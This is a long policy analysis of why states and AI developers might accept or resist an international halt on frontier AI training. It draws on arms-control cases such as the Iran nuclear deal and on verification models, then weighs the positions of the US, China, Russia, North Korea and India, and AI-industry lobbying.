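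In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time a defector needs to build what an agreement forbids after deciding to defect. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

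The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. It had led the negotiations but was the first party to leave. Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal. He said that its limits would expire too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. In a cable that later leaked, Britain's ambassador in Washington, Kim Darroch, suggested that ideology and personality had driven the decision, because the deal was Barack Obama's. Darroch was well placed to judge, but this was still an inference. Trump also said he wanted a better deal, which is consistent with being a holdout.

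Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them openly and in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far from the 90% that weapons makers prefer. Its officials presented each step as a reversible response to the withdrawal. The steps are consistent with bargaining, but also with a wish to get closer to a bomb. Iran had concealed nuclear work before the deal. An exile group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another near Qom in 2009. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies.

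On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* recalled. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended resumed later in 2025.

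The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, and the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against.

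In early November the United States carried out limited new strikes while Iran was considering Qatari proposals for nuclear talks, according to Ynetnews' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). That month Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025. They do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first strikes.

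The IAEA also cannot say what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* points out that the agency's figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for June 2025 that nobody has verified since. The IAEA's director general has said that this amount could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. In Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials say that the success of inspections after such a gap would depend heavily on how much access Iran allowed.

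Iran says it has not abandoned its NPT obligations. On 4 December, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran had been attacked three times during negotiations but was still ready to talk, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. The day before, US Vice-President JD Vance had met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate channels to Iran, as Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt* reported.

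### Why a state may refuse inspectors

According to the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, Iran's mission in Vienna said it fears inspections because the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors reported. The mission argued that nobody could guarantee the United States would not use the information for further attacks. A government with a hidden weapons programme might say the same, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control.

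Fearon's puzzle about wars also applies to weapons. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree on limits, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But those inspectors would also learn where to aim missiles, how weak the defences are and how the leader's bodyguards work.

An agreement's inspections must make cheating risky enough to deter it, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection does both, the states will not reach a deal.

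Invented numbers illustrate how this works in Coe and Vaynman's model. Two states share a stake worth 100. Without an agreement, if one state tries to arm, the other attacks to prevent it. The war destroys 10, leaving 70 to the attacker and 20 to the state that tried to arm. If that state had armed first, it could have secured 80. Each attempt to arm takes one period and reduces its payoff by 1.

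Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The agreement saves the 10 that war would destroy, so the reward for compliance can be at most 10. The threat of losing that reward deters cheating only if the loss is at least 50% likely. A successful attempt is evident without inspection, so inspectors must detect about 44% of unsuccessful ones (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5).

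The second requirement limits how much the monitoring state may gain from what inspectors see. That state could use the knowledge to attack, and the other could expel the inspectors and arm openly, so the agreement must be worth at least as much to each state as its alternative. If both discount the future by 1% per period, the requirement allows inspections to raise the value of war for the monitoring state from 70 to about 75 at most.

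| Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | Detection needed | Most that inspections can add to the value of war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 8 |
| 10% | 44% | 5 |
| 15% | 76% | 2 |

Faster arming makes an agreement harder to reach because it requires more intrusive inspections while reducing how much those inspections can be allowed to reveal.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office that protected Saddam Hussein and had also been in charge of hiding the programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, because Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work until Saddam's son-in-law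 defected, but they were wrong, and the mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Arms control agreements were easier to reach when states could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections to verify. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

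In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, until their government realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that officials worried about exposure. It is less clear how often this worry decided the outcome, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always raise it. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The theory also has trouble explaining the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members reached a deal even though they could not check compliance from outside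 and agreed to no inspections. The United States may have accepted it because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought it had little to lose.

The theory seems to explain the 2015 Iran deal's terms. Inspectors had close access to Iran's civilian nuclear plants but not to the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman attribute this limit to Iran's fear of giving the United States targets. The theory does not explain the deal's collapse, because inspections were working when the United States left.

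### When the government changes

A change of government explains the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal better than any failure of monitoring. Trump's administration abandoned a deal that Obama's had negotiated, although Iran's compliance had not changed. Formal ratification might have made leaving harder, but the United States also withdrew in 2002, under George W. Bush, from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the Senate had approved.

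Coe and Vaynman likewise attribute the end of the interwar naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two months after a party that had campaigned for them took power. The political change in India was partly one of degree, since an earlier government had prepared a test in 1995 but held back under American pressure.

New leaders can also make a state more cooperative. Yeltsin admitted to a biological weapons programme that Soviet leaders had denied for years, though his admission did not bind his successors. So it may be a mistake to classify a country permanently as a supporter or a spoiler, because the label may fit only its present government.

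States are less willing to sign an agreement when they know that another country's next leader could withdraw from it. When Iran and the Biden administration discussed restoring the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials said they could not give one. This is Fearon's commitment problem, except that the promise may fail because a different leader will be in office.

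Changes of leadership would be a serious problem for a halt to frontier AI that lasted decades, as Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might. The United States would hold five presidential elections in twenty years, and any of them could bring in a president who had campaigned against the agreement. China changes its leaders less often, but its policy could shift too.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

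Frontier training depends on chips that governments could track, so in one respect it is more like building battleships than making biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They think many AI agreements could probably be verified, given enough political will. In their view, most of the methods would need years of development, but physical inspections could start at once.

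They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. The Soviet and Iraqi cases support this, since defectors revealed what satellites and spies had missed. But by the time Pasechnik defected, the Soviet programme had run for well over a decade after the convention was signed, so an AI agreement could not rely on a defector arriving in time.

Devices attached to chips might do what the missile sensor did, showing whether a forbidden training run was under way without revealing anything else about the work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. If such a device worked, it would ease the tension between transparency and security. Without one, a government might refuse inspectors for the reasons Iran gives.

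The comparison with arms control is weakest on speed. North Korea took almost four years after leaving the NPT to conduct its first test, and private diplomacy after Pasechnik's defection took more than two years to produce an admission. Finke reports that developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, and therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement. A member that already had working data centres could move faster. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and complete a run a hundred times larger in less than twelve days.

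Coe and Vaynman argue that even very fast arming need not prevent an agreement if inspections are good enough and reveal nothing else of military value, because a cheater would gain no more of a head start than it could have had without an agreement. This might not hold for AI, because a country that had dismantled its data centres to comply would be slower to respond than if it had never signed.

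Unlike most weapons, AI chips also have civilian uses. Few people outside a military programme have any use for weaponised anthrax, but the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. Interwar aircraft are a closer parallel. The United States ruled out direct limits on military planes because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to the economy. The Scher draft takes a similar approach on a smaller scale by applying its ceiling to training runs whatever their purpose. This makes a violation easier to define but also deprives people of useful systems.

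AI models are also much easier to copy than weapons. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs, inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with production records. A trained model is a set of files, and watching a government delete one copy does not show that there are no others. A thief could also take a model out of a country whose government was complying. Copies need chips to run, so monitoring chips would still limit how widely anyone could use a hidden or stolen model. But an AI violation found late might be much harder to reverse.

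In one way, the comparison with nuclear weapons may make AI look harder to control than it is. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a government that understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because it would kill everyone, including its makers. A state can build nuclear weapons for protection and never use them, so North Korea and India had a reason to defect that would not exist with superintelligence. But this depends on governments sharing that view of the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might go ahead if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

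They also cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. The precedent is awkward because the strikes destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme but also led Iran to shut inspectors out of the sites they most needed to see.

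## States that might treat an AI agreement as a threat to identity or survival

A government might refuse to limit frontier AI because it thinks the limits would endanger the country, and another might demand limits because it thinks the country would be in danger without them. Which position a government takes depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence would be and what it expects its rivals to do.

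### Whether a state that understood the danger would join

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the danger would both keep to a ban and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. If a leader still did not understand the danger, they think a coalition of major powers could deter that leader by making clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival.

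Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. They start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. For that to happen, its capabilities would have to grow too fast for others to keep up, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman also think that developers would be most likely to lose control during a sudden leap in capabilities, and that even a state that kept control would have given a few people enormous power at home, probably ending liberal democracy in the United States.

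The opposing view is that losing the race is itself the threat to survival. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that states with superintelligence will dominate those without it, and argues that a comfortable American lead would give the country time to slow down when safety required it.

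Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously, so his argument is a problem for the claim that informed states would join a ban. Katzke and Futerman can answer part of it, because a rival would fear an American superintelligence that worked as intended at least as much as one that didn't, and good safety work therefore wouldn't remove the risk of a pre-emptive attack. Their argument about losing control is less effective against a government that expects control to be easy, because they show only that losing control would be a disaster.

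A simple model with invented numbers shows how far the two views differ. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a lasting agreement at 60, living under a victorious rival at 20 and catastrophe at 0. If it refuses the agreement, both sides race. If it joins, its rival either complies or cheats and wins. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever builds superintelligence. The table shows how likely the rival must be to comply before the government would join.

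| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds it | Trust needed by a government with an even chance of winning | Trust needed by a government with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | Certainty is not enough |
| 50% | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 7% | 11% |

A government that expects catastrophe needs hardly any trust in its rival to accept an agreement, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But a government that expects to win would refuse even a perfectly verified agreement unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 29%. Evidence of danger might persuade it to accept, but better inspections would not.

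The result also depends on what the government wants. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly seek security. If the likely winner valued victory no more than a lasting agreement, it would join at a 10% risk as long as it was at least 69% confident that its rival would comply.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a government would join an agreement if it understood the risk, but they come close to making this true by definition because they treat refusal as a sign that the government hasn't understood. No government has faced a fair test of the claim, which would require it to decide whether to join after publicly rating the risk very high and while able to verify its rivals' compliance.

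*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the Scher draft, is less optimistic about universal agreement. It describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In this world, some other states and companies are hostile to a halt, and a few are so attracted by the potential rewards that nothing would deter them. The countries that want a halt would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build rather than rely on threats. The paper's model is the wartime alliance, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Germany, or the one between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

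Those alliances show that bitter enemies can cooperate against a common threat. But they faced invading armies, which were plainly a threat and not an opportunity, whereas the members of an AI coalition would be giving up something they wanted. The alliances also ended soon after the threat did, and the Chinese civil war resumed. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat. This is a serious difficulty for a halt meant to last decades, because the longer it succeeded, the easier it would be for a new government to believe that the danger had never existed.

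### The United States

The Trump administration would probably say that AI is overwhelmingly good, that the United States leads the world in it and must continue to, and that Americans should manage its risks under their own laws. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

The United States' refusal to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is weaker evidence of how it would treat a safety treaty than it may seem. The statement, which about 60 countries including China endorsed, was about inclusive and sustainable AI and set no limits on frontier systems. Vice President JD Vance did tell the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain also declined to sign, partly because it wanted the statement to say more about national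 security.

In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Kratsios was objecting to who would make the rules. That objection might not apply to a direct bargain with China, though it probably would apply to the inspectors and technical body in the Scher draft.

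Trump went further in September 2026, after several AI executives called for slower development. He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive that a conference audience could hear, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit to Washington ended and with the AI dialogue just agreed, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. When a reporter asked that day whether the companies' new White House accord was binding, he called it "morally binding",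 according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026).

By November Trump sounded more flexible. He told Douthat on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, but would not accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. When Douthat said industry leaders had warned of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people claimed and that China would have the technology anyway, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Lautier is sceptical of the new tone, because an executive order of December 2025 had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lautier concludes that the only guardrails Trump accepts have yet to be written.

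Trump's answer to Douthat combines disbelief in the risk with fear of China, so addressing only one may not change his position. An alarming accident might convince him that the risk is real, but he could still say that American restraint achieves nothing while China continues. Proof that China had stopped would remove that fear, but he might then ask why either country needs to stop.

There is also some evidence that the United States sees leadership in superintelligence as part of its identity. Trump has said the country is proud to be the world leader in it and must "cherish" it, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name. But this doesn't show that the country would refuse to bargain over it, since politicians often trade away things they have boasted about.

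The government's actions suggest less fear of China than its statements do. It has warned about Chinese dominance while allowing Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips under licence, including the H200, as VOA reported. A government that thought Chinese AI threatened its survival would seem unlikely to allow this. The sales may keep China dependent on American chips, as their defenders argue, but they are also consistent with the government treating AI as one item in a trade negotiation. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) is more critical, arguing that treating technological primacy as a national security imperative lets the administration present any slowdown as dangerous. If so, fear of China may be a justification for a policy the administration would have preferred anyway.

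A Chinese offer to be the first to stop large training runs and admit inspectors would help to separate these motives. A government that mainly feared China should be very interested, while one that doubted the risk might take the concession and see no reason to reciprocate. An offer to freeze both countries at their present level, with the United States ahead, would test whether identity was the motive. A government that wanted only to stay ahead could accept it, but one that valued the pursuit of more advanced AI for its own sake would not. Nobody is known to have made either offer.

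### China

China's government presents itself as a supporter of safe AI and of every country's equal right to develop it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' progress. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for self-reliance in the chips and software behind it. In November 2026 he told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

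Chinese commentators tend to blame American attitudes for the race. *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times (环球时报), quoted Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University. She said that many American technology companies think the winner will take everything and that regulation will slow them down, whereas China already has a fairly complete system of AI rules, including rules for agents and human-like AI. She thinks competition between the two countries need not be zero-sum.

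China regulates AI more than the United States does, so Trump's statement that it has no guardrails is wrong. But its rules mainly concern what AI services offer the public and how companies handle content and data, and none is known to cap the computing power a developer may use. The rules show that the government is willing to control its companies, but they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit on the country's capabilities.

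A government can also keep a promise of "human control" while building very powerful systems, because a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds is technically still in control. In September 2024, China attended a conference in Seoul on military AI but did not endorse its non-binding blueprint, which about 60 countries supported. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

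China's emphasis on using AI throughout its economy may matter more. In August 2025 the government set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027. In *The AI Trilemma* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the race may depend less on who first builds the smartest model than on who puts AI to work across the economy. If Chinese leaders agree, they could accept a cap on training without feeling that they had surrendered, as long as existing systems stayed in use. But a country that believes it is behind also has a strategic reason to support limits that would stop the leader, so it would make the same statements whether it feared any superintelligence or only an American one.

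The Chinese government's behaviour after China caught up in AI would be more informative. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and the government still wanted limits, its concern about the risk would look sincere. If it demanded an end to chip controls before discussing any cap, it would appear to be bargaining. If it rejected equal limits until other countries formally recognised its right to develop AI, status might be the main obstacle. Other countries would give up little by offering that recognition, and a similar symbolic concession reduced anger in the experiments on sacred values.

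Even small questions of recognition, such as what to call AI, need care. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his name for AI, "super intelligence", and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. Mint reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. A treaty would contain hundreds of phrases with more at stake than this name.

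A treaty could also fail in China without anyone in Beijing deciding to break it. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and have little independence. In 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticised financial regulation, they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the huge finance company he founded, days before it was due. A leadership that can stop a company so quickly could enforce a ban on large training runs, but it could also tell a regulator to overlook a banned run.

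Chinese local officials want growth and prestige for their regions, and some would protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local officials under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A company might also evade a compute ceiling by training several smaller models on undeclared chips and combining them later. American intelligence agencies might wrongly attribute any of these violations to an order from Xi, as Kydd and Walter's model would predict. Central inspection teams and the existing Party committees inside many technology companies might catch some violations if the leadership wanted them caught.

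The leadership's incentives may change too. As long as China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, other countries can threaten to cut off its supply. The self-reliance that Xi wants would weaken that threat, and tracking all new chips would then require access to Chinese factories. This is Greenhill and Major's point about opportunity, which applies at least as strongly to the United States, whose companies already design most of the best chips.

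### Russia and North Korea

There is little public evidence of how Russia or North Korea would respond to a cap on frontier training. Neither has a developer close to the frontier, so they would lose less from a cap than the United States or China would.

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but in the same talk he said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. In November 2023 he complained that Western AI models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and he called for more Russian models. His government would describe this as technological sovereignty. His complaint suggests an objection based on identity, though one that would apply more to foreign control of AI than to limits that bound everyone.

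Russia's vote at the UN is less encouraging. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166–3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The resolution dealt with weapons rather than frontier models, but Russia opposed even a commitment to talk.

Russia might join an AI agreement for the standing it would bring. Offering Russia a seat beside the United States and China on the Scher draft's Executive Council would be a useful way to test this. If Russia accepted and let inspectors work, its resistance probably came from being excluded. If it instead used the seat to obstruct every decision, it would be an inside spoiler with better information than it had before joining.

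North Korea is a harder case because its leaders connect weapons closely with survival. A 2022 law declared its status as a nuclear power irreversible. AI does not yet seem as central to the leaders' idea of survival, but state media reported in September 2025 that Kim Jong Un had called it a top priority for military drones. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that he does not want to die. But his nuclear programme exposed the country to sanctions and possible attack for decades, so he evidently accepts large risks for something he thinks will protect him. He might see superintelligence as protection or as suicide, depending on whom he believes, and he has little reason to trust American scientists.

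North Korea could afford to break the Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 1,000 H100 chips would cost $31 million. Running at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, they would reach the ceiling in about twelve days. The FBI blamed North Korea for a single theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. Getting the chips past export controls and running them undetected would be much harder than paying for them. A run just over the ceiling would produce a model roughly like those that already existed in 2025, so the violation would damage trust more than the balance of power, at least at first.

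### Countries that would be kept behind

India is the most obvious large country that might refuse limits as unfair, since it has long refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI meant ensuring access for all, especially the developing countries that lack computing power, talent and money. India signed the summit's statement, and it has been buying chips to provide cheap computing power to its own researchers and companies. This record suggests that India would ask what it was getting in return for accepting limits, but gives no sign that it would try to wreck an AI agreement.

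India could fairly object that the Scher draft would let American and Chinese companies keep using models trained far above the ceiling, which no Indian company could lawfully match. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date favoured China over India in a similar way. The agreement would also be awkward for China, which has presented itself as the champion of developing countries' right to AI but, as co-enforcer, would have to deny them that right.

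An offer of cheap, guaranteed access to existing models should satisfy a country that mainly wants the benefits of AI. If the country instead asked for a vote on when to raise the limit on AI development, its concern would be its standing in the international order. A country that refused both and kept building its own models would need closer attention, though it might only doubt that the two leading powers would keep their promises.

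### Leaders and their publics

Public opinion does not explain the US government's refusal to slow AI development. In a national survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). About eight in ten considered keeping AI under human control an important priority for government.

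Republicans had been trying to appear concerned about AI before the November elections, and Trump's statements made this harder, according to the summary of a podcast by Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*. The party lost both the House and the Senate, according to Douthat, Messick and Court (2026), in *60 Minutes Transcript*, though voters had many reasons besides AI for voting against it. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. But a new majority cannot produce a treaty by itself, because the president must negotiate it and two thirds of the Senate must approve it.

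Wanting slower AI is also different from supporting a treaty. The survey did not ask about Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or about a halt that China might secretly ignore. A politician who opposed an agreement would raise both, and some of the 64% might agree with him.

Chinese people seem more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. But Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. They may also have been cautious about criticising a technology their government promotes. Approving of AI products is very different from treating AI as sacred, and a ceiling that left those products available might not upset many people.

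Chinese leaders have a domestic audience even though they do not face competitive elections. The Party teaches that foreign powers humiliated China in the 19th century through unequal treaties, and nationalists could present intrusive inspections, or a permanent American lead, as a repeat of that humiliation. Leaders who had encouraged this resentment might find it hard to compromise. But they can also censor critics, so if Chinese negotiators claim that their public would never accept a term, the claim deserves less weight than it would from an elected government.

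Researchers could measure part of this by asking people in both countries the question that Ginges and colleagues used to identify sacred values. If hardly anyone in either country considered AI development sacred, a leader who cited national identity as a reason to refuse would probably be speaking for himself or a small circle around him.

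## Developers and movements with ideological commitments to building AI

A treaty on frontier AI would bind states, and each state would have to bind its own developers through domestic law. A developer that wanted to defeat an agreement would have to influence governments or get out of their reach. It could lobby against ratification, fund candidates who would vote no, or move staff and computing abroad. It could also release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Until an agreement takes effect, most of this is legal and counts only as opposition.

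### Lobbying and election money

In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could block a treaty. Congress would probably also have to pass a law letting officials cap training runs and inspect data centres, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry-backed group Leading the Future, made the same point about AI regulation after the November 2026 elections.

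Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs that supports light federal regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the network $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). A rival network, Public First, favors stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

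The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Manhattan Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

Bores's defeat drew such strong objections from OpenAI employees that Brockman withdrew another $25 million he had planned to give. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Voters were angry about data centres, and by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Committees linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina (UA.News, *AI-linked committees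 spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). It was the biggest general-election bet by AI super PACs (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, while Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won. Many of the 41 had safe seats, so the count is weak evidence of what the money achieved. The money also did not buy reliable allies. After Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

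The industry may have helped to defeat one politician who threatened it, but it did not win over the public. A treaty's opponents might not need public support, since winning over a few undecided senators could be enough to block it. The networks were fighting mainly over whether states could write their own AI laws, though, and none of this money was about a treaty. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). That is about twice what Leading the Future spent, but both men also have large interests in cryptocurrency, so much of their giving may have had nothing to do with AI.

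### Leaving the country and releasing the weights

Developers can threaten to leave a jurisdiction without following through. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

A developer can move its computing to another country more easily than it can move the whole company. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips that American export controls barred from China.

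The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the Scher draft, expects developers to try similar things under an agreement. So few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of emigrants could matter. The team proposes a "do-not-assist" duty, under which members would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund safer work for those who stopped. The duty would be easier to enforce against an American in Dubai than against a foreign researcher who goes home, and many researchers at American laboratories are foreign.

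A release of model weights would be the hardest thing for an agreement to undo. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could not get them back. In July 2024 Meta openly released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 38 times the Scher draft's ceiling on training compute. Since that draft would let people keep using existing systems, a developer that expected an agreement could legally publish its best model the week before.

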